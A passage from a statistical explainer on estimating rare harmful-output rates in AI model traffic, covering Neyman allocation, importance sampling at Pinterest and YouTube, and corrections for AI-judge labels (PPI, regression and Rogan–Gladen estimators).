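| 0 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.46 |
| 4 | about 100 | about 1.6 |

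An exponent of 1 raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Drawing by views alone would have needed more than three times as many labels to get an interval that narrow. An exponent of 4 raised the violating share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at an exponent of 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Those estimates also averaged 7.5% too high, which Dobi and colleagues attribute to the ratio estimator being unstable when so few items dominate.

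The effective sample size is (Σa)² / Σa², where a is a draw's weight, C / p. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal and falls as they become more unequal. The number of draws divided by the effective sample size is the design effect, 1 + cv², the rule that failed in the constructed week. That rule is misleading here too: at an exponent of 1, the effective sample size fell by 57% while the estimate became much more precise, because the violating posts mostly had small weights. An effective sample size as low as 100 from 10,000 draws is still a useful warning. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violating posts.

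Pinterest also simulated a risk score that gets worse with time. Moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. This is because the weights correct for the sampling probabilities actually used, whether or not the score predicts violations. Even after severe deterioration, the interval was about 12% narrower than with no score. The effective sample size barely changed, while the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest monitors both. When it replaces the model behind the score, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

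In typical configurations with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's rate with 80% power, assuming that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, difficult labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and more labels would not fix this.

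### The best way to divide an audit

The same idea works with categories in place of a continuous score. In stratified sampling, the auditor decides in advance to audit nₕ outputs in category h, then weights each category's sample harm rate by its known share Wₕ. Leaving out the finite population correction, the variance is

Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ,

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the harm label in the category, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

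Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show what one more audit is worth. It lowers the variance by Wₕ²Sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)). If that amount is larger in one category than in another, the auditor gains by moving an audit there. The best division is the one at which no such move helps, and with large samples this means that WₕSₕ / nₕ is the same everywhere. Therefore

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₕSₕ.

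Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Substituting it into the variance gives (Σ WₕSₕ)² / n. If an audit in category h takes time cₕ, the best number of audits there is proportional to WₕSₕ / √cₕ. A category whose transcripts take four times as long to read should therefore get half as many audits, relative to the other categories, as it would if reading times were equal.

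In the constructed week, WₕSₕ is 5% × 0.140 = 0.0070 for the sensitive topic and 95% × 0.0316 = 0.0300 for everything else, so the topic should get 0.0070 / 0.0370, or 19%, of the audits. In a second constructed case, a risk flag picks out 1% of traffic, and the harm rate is 10% among flagged outputs and 0.01% among the rest. The table compares the methods for an audit of 20,000 outputs.

| | Sensitive topic | Risk flag |
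|---|---|---|
| Category's share of traffic | 5% | 1% |
| Harm rate inside / outside | 2% / 0.1% | 10% / 0.01% |
| Overall harm rate | 0.195% | 0.110% |
| Category's share of audits, Neyman allocation | 19% | 23% |
| Harmful outputs expected, plain random sample | 39 | 22 |
| Harmful outputs expected, Neyman allocation | 92 | 467 |
| Variance saving, post-stratification | 0.9% | 9% |
| Variance saving, Neyman allocation | 30% | 85% |

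In the second case, a plain random sample would have to contain about 132,000 outputs to match the 20,000 audited under Neyman allocation.

The rule for a continuous score is almost the same. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The best probability of sampling a video is proportional to its share of views times the square root of the violation rate among videos with its score. The rule uses the square root because the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no label is close to the square root of its rate. If one group of videos has 100 times the violation rate of another, YouTube should sample views of the first group ten times as heavily.

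Pinterest's scores need not be probabilities, so the best exponent depends on how quickly the violation rate rises with the score. In Pinterest's simulation, the odds of a violation are proportional to (s / (1 − s))^4.5, where s is the score. At low scores, the square root of these odds is roughly proportional to s^2.25, which suggests an exponent a little above 2. This is consistent with the interval being narrower with an exponent of 2 than with an exponent of 1.

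### Why the information is worth more before the draw

Post-stratification can correct the mix of outputs in a sample, but it cannot add harmful ones. Neyman allocation adds them, and the variance of the harm label divides in a way that shows how much this is worth. Writing S̄ for Σ WₕSₕ,

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)² + Σ Wₕ(Sₕ − S̄)² + S̄².

Post-stratification removes only the first term, the differences in harm rate between categories. The course notes *Stratified Sampling* explain that proportional allocation, in which the auditor sets each category's share of the audit to its share of traffic in advance, gains only from those differences too. Neyman allocation removes both that term and Σ Wₕ(Sₕ − S̄)², the differences in standard deviation, leaving only S̄².

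When harm is rare, the squared differences between categories' harm rates are tiny. Standard deviations are close to the square roots of those rates, so they differ much more. For the sensitive topic, differences in harm rate account for 0.9% of the variance and differences in standard deviation for 29%. For the risk flag, the figures are 9% and 76%. A sample designed in advance is therefore not subject to the earlier limit on post-stratification, which can never save a larger fraction than the worst category's harm rate.

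The audit does not have to be divided in exactly the optimal proportions. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation, proves that there is a flat region around the optimum, where changing the allocation has little effect on the variance of the estimate. This region is wide for the constructed risk flag.

| Flagged outputs' share of the audit | Change in variance from a plain random sample |
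|---|---|
| 1% (proportional) | −9% |
| 10% | −82% |
| 23% (Neyman) | −85% |
| 50% | −81% |
| 90% | −10% |
| 95% | +79% |

In the constructed week, the faulty script took 15% of its sample from the sensitive topic, a share that happened to fall inside the flat region for that topic. Its reweighted estimate therefore had 29% less variance than the estimate from a plain sample.

### Harm in thinly sampled traffic

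In the last row of that table, only 1,000 of the 20,000 audits cover the unflagged 99% of traffic. In about 90% of samples drawn this way, the unflagged part contains no harmful output, and the estimate is about 0.100%, when the true rate is 0.110%. Most of the other samples contain one, which almost doubles the estimate because each audited transcript from the unflagged part represents nearly 0.1% of all traffic.

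Neyman allocation reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The 15,349 unflagged outputs it selects for audit contain 1.5 harmful ones on average, and each counts 30 times as much as a harmful flagged output. These harmful unflagged outputs account for 77% of the remaining variance. In 22% of audits, reviewers find no harmful unflagged outputs. If the flagged outputs then show exactly the expected 10% rate, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.091% to 0.109% and just misses the true rate.

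YouTube has had the same difficulty. In Liu's example, a sample of 10,000 videos should contain an average of 6.7 violating videos from the low-risk group. About a third of the time it contains five or fewer, and the calculated standard error is then at least 9% too small. Sampling the low-risk group less makes this worse. A stratified version of the Wilson interval worked well for YouTube's videos, among the interval methods Liu considered. It adds imaginary observations to each group.

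One protection is to mix in some plain random sampling. If a fraction λ of the draws ignores the score, no output can count more than 1/λ times as much as it would in a plain sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. If an auditor in the constructed case planned to take 95% of the sample from flagged outputs but drew a quarter of it by plain random sampling instead, flagged outputs would make up about 72% of the sample. The 79% increase in variance would become a 68% reduction.

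Pinterest looks for days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the estimate. When widely viewed violating posts recur, experts decide whether each reflects an unclear policy, a new kind of abuse or a labelling mistake. I would want a similar check in a harm audit, since one wrong label on a heavily weighted output could move the estimated rate as much as a real change in the model. Removing heavily weighted outputs because they look like outliers would bias the estimate downwards.

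*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) found that sampling by risk score can give a less precise estimate than plain random sampling if the score is a very bad predictor. The paper also recommends fixing the sample size. Flipping a separate weighted coin for each output makes the number of audits random, which is awkward for a fixed budget and can add variance.

A risk score that works well for one harm can be useless for another. If a second harm is equally common in flagged and unflagged traffic, the 23% allocation raises the variance of its estimated rate by 28% compared with a plain sample. Pinterest sets its sampling parameters separately for each policy, but a developer that wants one audit to cover many harms would have to compromise.

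### Choosing the division without knowing the harm rates

Neyman allocation requires each category's standard deviation, which depends on the harm rates that the audit is supposed to find. A pilot audit of a few outputs in every category can provide estimates, but when harm is rare, a small pilot will usually find none in most categories. The formula will then give those categories none of the remaining audits, because their estimated standard deviations will be zero.

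Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of dividing an audit sample in a simulation with five categories, where error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Dividing the sample using estimates from a very small pilot gave 4 to 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal allocation. Updating the estimates after every label and always choosing the category that looked most useful gave 5 to 79 times the ideal allocation's error. Auditing the same number in each category gave only 1.4 to 1.5 times. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites Cai and Rafi, who similarly showed that noise in a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

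The method Morikawa and colleagues propose stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the same simulation. Before each audit, it draws a plausible variance for every category from the range consistent with the labels so far, then audits the category where the drawn variances imply the largest improvement. A category with few labels has a wide range, so it still gets some audits. For deployed systems, they also advise a minimum number of audits in each category, because a rule that optimizes one average can neglect small groups that matter for safety.

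A simpler safeguard is to add imaginary observations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses pilots of ten outputs per category and adds half an error and half a correct output to each. A category with no errors then has an estimated error rate of 4.5% instead of zero. This prevents the worst failures, but the auditor still learns little about rare harm. In the constructed week, pilots of ten would find no harm in either category 81% of the time. In those cases the two categories would look equally risky, so the auditor would divide the audit by traffic share and save only about 0.9%.

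Previous audits or an automatic classifier can provide better information. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, grouped online comments by a classifier's toxicity score to estimate how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed. About 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic, and the best combination of grouping and pilot allocation reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. Because people supplied the labels, a poor classifier would have made the estimate less precise but not biased.

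In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided a pilot by having a smaller language model answer each exam question ten times. They then grouped the questions by how much the smaller model's answers varied. Compared with plain sampling, squared error was 91% as large under proportional allocation, 84% under allocation guided by the smaller model, and 83% under the ideal allocation. Sampling individual questions by the smaller model's uncertainty did no better than plain sampling, because questions it wrongly treated as easy received weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

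Rough guesses about harm rates are often good enough because the saving changes little when the allocation of audits is somewhat off. If the developer in the constructed case believed that unflagged traffic had a harm rate of 0.1%, ten times the true figure, it would give flagged outputs 9% of the audits instead of 23%, but the saving would still be 81%.

### Combining categories with a risk score

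An auditor can also fix the number of audits in each category and use a risk score to choose which of its outputs to audit. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) propose this for monitoring deployed classifiers. They divide the audits between categories in proportion to size because they consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible without many labels. They then weight each sampled item to correct for its unequal chance of selection within its category.

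They tested the method on six datasets. The one most like a harm audit was proprietary, with 342,035 cases and an error rate of 0.44%. The figures below show how many times larger the squared error of plain random sampling was than the method's.

| Method | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Risk score only | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Categories and risk score | 6.3 | 4.5 |

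With 500 labels, the combination looks clearly better than the risk score alone, although the figure for the risk score alone has a standard error of 1.0. With 2,500 labels, the difference is well within the simulation's error. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, the risk score alone did better, at 3.4 against 2.2 for the combination. On a small breast cancer dataset, the combination reached 1.65, while the risk score alone did slightly worse than plain sampling.

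Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove when combining categories with the risk score works better than using the score alone. Fixing each category's share of the audit removes random variation in how many audited outputs come from each category, but it also stops the score from sending extra audits to a risky category. If those extra audits were valuable enough, the combination does worse than the score alone.

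This matters a lot when harm is concentrated. In the constructed case with the risk flag, suppose the flag both defines the categories and is the only risk information. Proportional allocation then gives flagged outputs 1% of the audits, and because the score cannot distinguish outputs within either category, the combined method reduces the variance by only 9%. Drawing flagged outputs more often, without fixing the number in each category, would reduce it by about 85%. Proportional allocation would work better with categories that have similar harm rates, such as languages or model versions, because the risk score could then be used to concentrate audits on the riskier outputs within each category.

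## An AI judge on every transcript and human reviewers on a few

Pinterest's sampling weights don't correct its language model's labelling mistakes, but a developer can correct for such mistakes by combining two sets of labels. A language model acting as an AI judge labels every output as harmful or not, and human reviewers label a small random sample of the same outputs. The judge's verdict is the auxiliary variable. The developer knows its average over all outputs and uses the human labels to estimate how far that average is from the harm rate.

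### The judge's average and a correction

Let y be the human label and x the judge's verdict, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The difference estimator is

μx + (ȳ − x̄).

The estimated harmful-output rate is the share of all traffic that the judge flags plus the average gap in the audit sample, where the gap is the human label minus the judge label. If the judge flags too much, the average gap is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the sample's average gap, averaged over repeated random samples, equals the average gap across all traffic.

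The regression estimator from the section on Laplace, ȳ + b(μx − x̄), is more flexible. Setting b to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 10 million outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9,000 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, or 0.190% of the traffic. Reviewers label 20,000 random outputs, which by chance include 44 flagged outputs instead of the expected 38. They find that 21 of the 44 are harmful, and they also find two harmful outputs that the judge missed.

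| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 18,990 / 10,000,000 | 0.190% |
| Human labels alone | 23 / 20,000 | 0.115% |
| Difference estimator | 0.190% + (0.115% − 0.220%) | 0.085% |
| Regression estimator, b = 0.477 | 0.115% + 0.477 × (0.190% − 0.220%) | 0.101% |

The difference estimator overcorrects because it subtracts one harmful output for each surplus flagged output in the sample, although only about half of flagged outputs are harmful. Scaling the correction by the slope b fixes this because, for a yes-or-no verdict, b equals the harm rate among flagged outputs minus the harm rate among unflagged outputs.

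### How much the judge saves

The regression estimator reduces the variance by ρ², so the saving depends on the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. Let r be the judge's recall, f its false positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags), and g the share of all outputs that it flags:

g = rp + f(1 − p).

The covariance of two yes-or-no variables is the share of outputs for which both are yes, minus the product of their separate shares. Here that is rp − pg, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(r − f). The variances are p(1 − p) and g(1 − g), so

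ρ² = p(1 − p)(r − f)² / g(1 − g).

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic flagged | 0.190% | 1.089% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 47% | 8% |
| Correlation with the human label | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Variance saving | 43% | 7% |
| Plain random sample with the same precision as 20,000 audits | 34,800 | 21,600 |

Both judges catch 90% of harmful outputs and pass at least 99% of harmless ones. The second is much less useful because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate on harmless outputs produces eleven false alarms for every harmful output caught.

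When harm is rare, the saving is close to the judge's recall times its precision, which is 90% × 47% for the first judge. Catching every harmful output would raise that judge's saving from 43% to 50%, while halving its false positive rate would raise it to 58%. To save about 80%, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless output in 10,000.

The difference estimator does worse. Its variance is 10% higher than that of the human labels alone with the first judge, and ten times as high with the second. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for when such an estimator helps. If the audit covers a small share of the traffic, the covariance between prediction and label must be more than half the variance of the predictions. When harm is rare and the judge answers yes or no, more than half of the flagged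 outputs must therefore be harmful.

A developer that runs the judge before choosing the audit sample can gain much more. Under the Neyman allocation from the previous section, flagged outputs would get 9% of the 20,000 audits with the first judge and 23% with the second, reducing the variance by 88% and 83%, respectively. Even a judge with eleven false alarms per catch is very useful for choosing which outputs to audit. As with the risk flag in that section, most of the remaining variance comes from the few harmful outputs in unflagged traffic.

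### The same estimators under newer names

Machine-learning researchers call the difference estimator prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version, PPI++, adds a tuning parameter. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares their formulas with those of survey statistics. PPI for a mean is identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator with the tuning parameter in place of the slope. PPI is guaranteed to be valid even when the predictions are poor. The same guarantee defines the older methods, which statisticians call model-assisted.

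Mozer finds that the two traditions differ mainly in what they assume about the data. Survey statisticians usually rely on design-based inference, which treats the outputs as fixed and only the choice of sample as random. PPI treats the outputs as independent draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's mean. Both give the same estimate, but the survey interval is for the harmful-output rate in last week's traffic, while the PPI interval is for the underlying rate of the process that produced that traffic. Deming called these enumerative and analytic questions, respectively.

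Survey statisticians typically get their predictions by fitting a model to the audit sample itself, using variables recorded for the whole population, whereas PPI usually takes predictions from a separately trained model and treats it as a black box. Song and colleagues warn against using the same labels both to train the predictor and to correct it, which they call double-dipping. In their test on housing prices, double-dipping produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should. A developer that rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the audit labels runs a similar risk, which it can avoid by using a separate set of labels to revise the prompt.

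PPI is often presented with one correction for the whole sample, but Mozer shows that this correction cancels when a developer subtracts one group's estimate from another's. Any difference in the judge's average error between the groups is then left uncorrected. Suppose that English and Spanish outputs both have a harm rate of 0.1%, and the judge has 90% recall in both languages but a false positive rate of 0.1% in English and 0.3% in Spanish. With a single correction, the Spanish rate would appear 0.2 percentage points higher, a false difference twice as large as the harm rate. Adding human labels would not reduce this error, but using a separate correction for each language would, although each correction would rest on fewer labels.

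Mozer also notes that providers often update language models without announcing it. If one version of the judge labels the audit sample and a later version labels the rest of the traffic, the correction will reflect the earlier version's errors, which may differ from the later version's. The developer should therefore record the judge's version and use the same one for both.

### When the judge covers only a sample

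Running a judge on every output may cost too much. The developer can instead run it on a large random sample and have people label a random subset of that sample. This is two-phase sampling, the arrangement mentioned earlier for Clio's topic shares. The judge's average is now an estimate too. For the difference estimator with separate samples for people and the judge, Mozer gives the variance as

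Se² / n + Sx² / m,

where n is the number of outputs that people label, m is the number that only the judge labels, Se² is the variance of the gap between human and judge labels, and Sx² is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The second term disappears when the judge covers the whole population, because its average is then a known constant.

The regression estimator has a simpler form when people label a subset of the judged outputs. Now let m be the total number of judged outputs. For a much larger population, the variance is

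Sy²(1 − ρ²) / n + Sy²ρ² / m.

The first term comes from the variation in harm that the judge's verdicts do not predict, and only more human labels can reduce it. The second comes from the variation the verdicts do predict, and judging more transcripts reduces it. Using the judge lowers the variance by a fraction ρ²(1 − n/m) compared with Sy² / n for human labels alone.

| Outputs judged, with 20,000 also labelled by people | Saving, false positive rate 0.1% | Saving, false positive rate 1% |
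|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 21% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 6% |
| 200,000 | 38% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% | 7% |
| All 10 million | 43% | 7% |

Having the judge label ten times as many outputs as people do gives 90% of the possible saving, so a developer that uses the judge only for this purpose has little reason to run it on every output. Choosing the audit sample by the judge's verdict, however, requires the judge to label many outputs, because it flags so few. The first judge would have to label more than 900,000 to find enough flagged outputs for the 9% of audits that Neyman allocation assigns to them.

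### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction starts from the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation for g above to get the harm rate:

p = (g − f) / (r − f).

For the first constructed judge, this gives (0.190% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. The developer has to estimate r and f from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

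Pinterest uses the same equation to work out how its language model's errors affect the measured violation rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true violation rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all measured violations false. With 90% recall, the measured rate is 90% too high. Lower recall has a limited effect, and reducing it to 50% would still leave the measured rate 50% too high. False positives add a relative error of roughly f / p, which grows without limit as the true rate falls. At a true rate of 0.01%, the same model would report about eleven times the true figure. At about 1%, its false positives and misses would cancel almost exactly. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

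Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors the model's errors against human labels. It applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. The first constructed judge is far above the one-tenth threshold, since its false positive rate is more than half its measured rate.

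The correction adds uncertainty. In Dobi and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected estimate, uncertainty in f is the largest source of variance when violations are rare, so a developer needs many human-labelled harmless outputs to estimate f precisely. A random audit of 20,000 outputs provides almost 20,000 of them, but that may not be enough. With the second constructed judge, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.079 percentage points, about 80% of the harm rate, and roughly one audit in ten would give a negative estimate.

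The choice of outputs for people to label also matters. A validation set of hard, borderline examples will probably overstate the false positive rate for ordinary traffic. If such a set gave a false positive rate of 0.3% for the first judge, the corrected harm rate would be negative even though the judge had flagged 9,000 harmful outputs. Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation sample with the same probabilities as its main sample and applying the same weights.

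### Comparing the corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods when people label a random subset. They prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. With the best tuning, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator, including PPI, can get from a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge covers all the traffic, their formulas give the following variances for the two constructed judges, relative to human labels alone.

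| Method | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression estimator (PPI++) | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 1.10 | 10.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.35 | 12.6 |

Chen and colleagues' simulations cover much more common outcomes, with true rates from 10% to 90%. Each simulation used 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The judges' recall and specificity (the share of negatives they correctly pass) ranged from 60% to 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

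They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The data covered Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 random splits, each using a tenth of the human choices for the correction, 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some pairings, the interval from the judge's uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate. These tests used fewer than 50 human labels at a time and had win rates near 50%, so they give little evidence of how the intervals would behave when only a handful of outputs are harmful.

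Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend Rogan–Gladen for cases where the human labels come from a different population. They argue that Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs to be the same in both populations, while PPI requires the average gap between human and judge labels to be the same. That gap usually changes when the harm rate does. In their simulation, the judge's error rates stayed fixed while the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased among the estimators they compared.

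The choice between them therefore depends on what is likely to change. Suppose a developer uses last month's human labels to correct this month's judge results, and last month matched the first constructed case. The table shows the average estimates after two changes.

| | Harm rate doubles | Judge's false positive rate rises to 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.200% | 0.100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.200% | 0.156% |
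| Difference estimator | 0.190% | 0.150% |
| Regression estimator | 0.143% | 0.124% |

When harm doubles, the regression estimator misses more than half of the increase because it still uses a slope suited to the old harm rate. When only the judge's errors change, the Rogan–Gladen estimate rises by 56% even though harm has not changed. A new random audit each month would remove both problems for all three methods, and the regression estimator would then be the best choice because it has the lowest variance.

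Lee and colleagues also give a condition for how accurate a judge must be for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% recall would need a false positive rate below about 0.07% to meet the condition.

A judge's score can provide more information than a verdict alone. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that shifting or rescaling the score does not improve on PPI++ in large samples. An improvement requires a curve relating the score to the harm rate, such as one in which the harm rate stays near zero until the score is high and then rises steeply. A single harm category may have too few human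 labels to show that curve, so their method learns it from related tasks and uses the target task's own labels only for the correction. If the curve is wrong for that task, the estimate is less precise, but the correction still removes the bias.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the shortage of labels by limiting how far the estimated recall and false positive rate can move from what the human-labelled sample suggests. This adds a small bias but lowers variance. Their method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. The method could have difficulty when harm is rare, because the limits are 75%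 credible intervals that initially treat every recall as equally likely. If the human sample contains no harmful output, a central interval runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which would exclude the constructed judges' true recall of 90%.

### Reusing human labels across models

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, but measuring them on one model's outputs and reusing them for other models can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. They judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw the reasoning without the final answer, and the true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. The next table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals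 in parentheses.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

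In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, so the error rates estimated from Qwen's labels were wrong for Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, and its interval also missed the true value.

Fiedler proposes checking Youden's J, the judge's recall plus specificity minus one, for each model. A low J makes corrected estimates unstable, and a difference in J between models is a warning against sharing labels. The judge clearly failed this check in biology. In mathematics, however, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the shared correction still produced a false gap of about nine points. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen when one model's labels are used for another, so it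 does not avoid this problem.

Youden's J is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness when harm is rare. The two constructed judges have nearly equal J, 0.899 and 0.890, but their variance savings are 43% and 7%. J also barely changes in the earlier table, where a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate lowers it from 0.899 to 0.8985 but raises the Rogan–Gladen estimate by more than half. A developer that reuses labels needs to compare false positive rates with the harm rate. Checking a difference that small takes tens of thousands of human labels for each model, which is enough to use the regression estimator for each model separately.

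### When the reviewers are wrong

All these methods correct the judge toward the human labels. Emmenegger and colleagues call human labels the ground truth because those labels define what the study is measuring, but they do not claim that the labels are free of error. Lee and colleagues assume that human reviewers agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared labels from trained but non-expert reviewers with labels settled by policy experts in two policy areas. Using the majority vote of three reviewers instead of a single reviewer's label lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one area and 1.3 in the other. Single reviewers' false positive rates must therefore have been at least that high on these test sets. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer difficult cases, but even a tenth of that error rate would seriously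 distort an estimate of a 0.1% harm rate.

Suppose that reviewers in the constructed case miss 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly mark 0.05% of harmless ones as harmful. A random audit of 20,000 outputs will then contain, on average, 18 correct harmful labels and ten false ones, for a measured harmful rate of 0.14%. Every method above will therefore give estimates that average about 0.14% instead of the true 0.1%. Even a perfect AI judge would not help, because the correction would raise its accurate 0.1% to match the reviewers' rate.

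Few labels are in doubt, so rereading can remove much of this error with little work. An expert could check the 28 outputs that reviewers marked harmful and the 22 or so that the judge flagged but reviewers passed. If the expert makes no mistakes, and the judge and the reviewers miss different outputs, these checks would bring the average estimate to about 0.099%. The first reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. If they tend to copy it, the judge will appear more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

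Rereading only these outputs cannot find harm that both the judge and the reviewers missed. If an unclear definition leads both to pass the same kind of harmful response, their labels will agree and the estimate will be too low. To check for this, an expert would have to read a random sample of the outputs both passed. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 3,000 of them would show only that the harm rate among such outputs is below about 0.1%, and this limit is no lower than the rate the audit is meant to measure.

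## ChatGPT traffic whose category shares keep changing

Known category shares help only if they describe the traffic that the sample came from. Writing fell from about a third of consumer ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about a fifth in September 2026. When harmful outputs are rare, shares that are a few percentage points out of date can add far more error than correct shares would remove.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

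*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that seeking information now accounts for about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages, roughly the same share as writing. The figure comes from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a set of monthly usage statistics that anyone can download. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) contains an earlier series. The table compares the two series, using the Signals figures given in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

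| Topic | 2025 paper, July 2024 | 2025 paper, July 2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | About 29% | About 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help, such as programming | 12% | About 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia, mostly images | 2% | Just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

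Some of these changes were sudden. Multimedia's share spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then partly fell back. It rose again after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, reaching 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025. The 2025 paper attributes most of the fall to changing habits among existing users, which a developer that tracked only new sign-ups would have missed.

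### Whether the two series match

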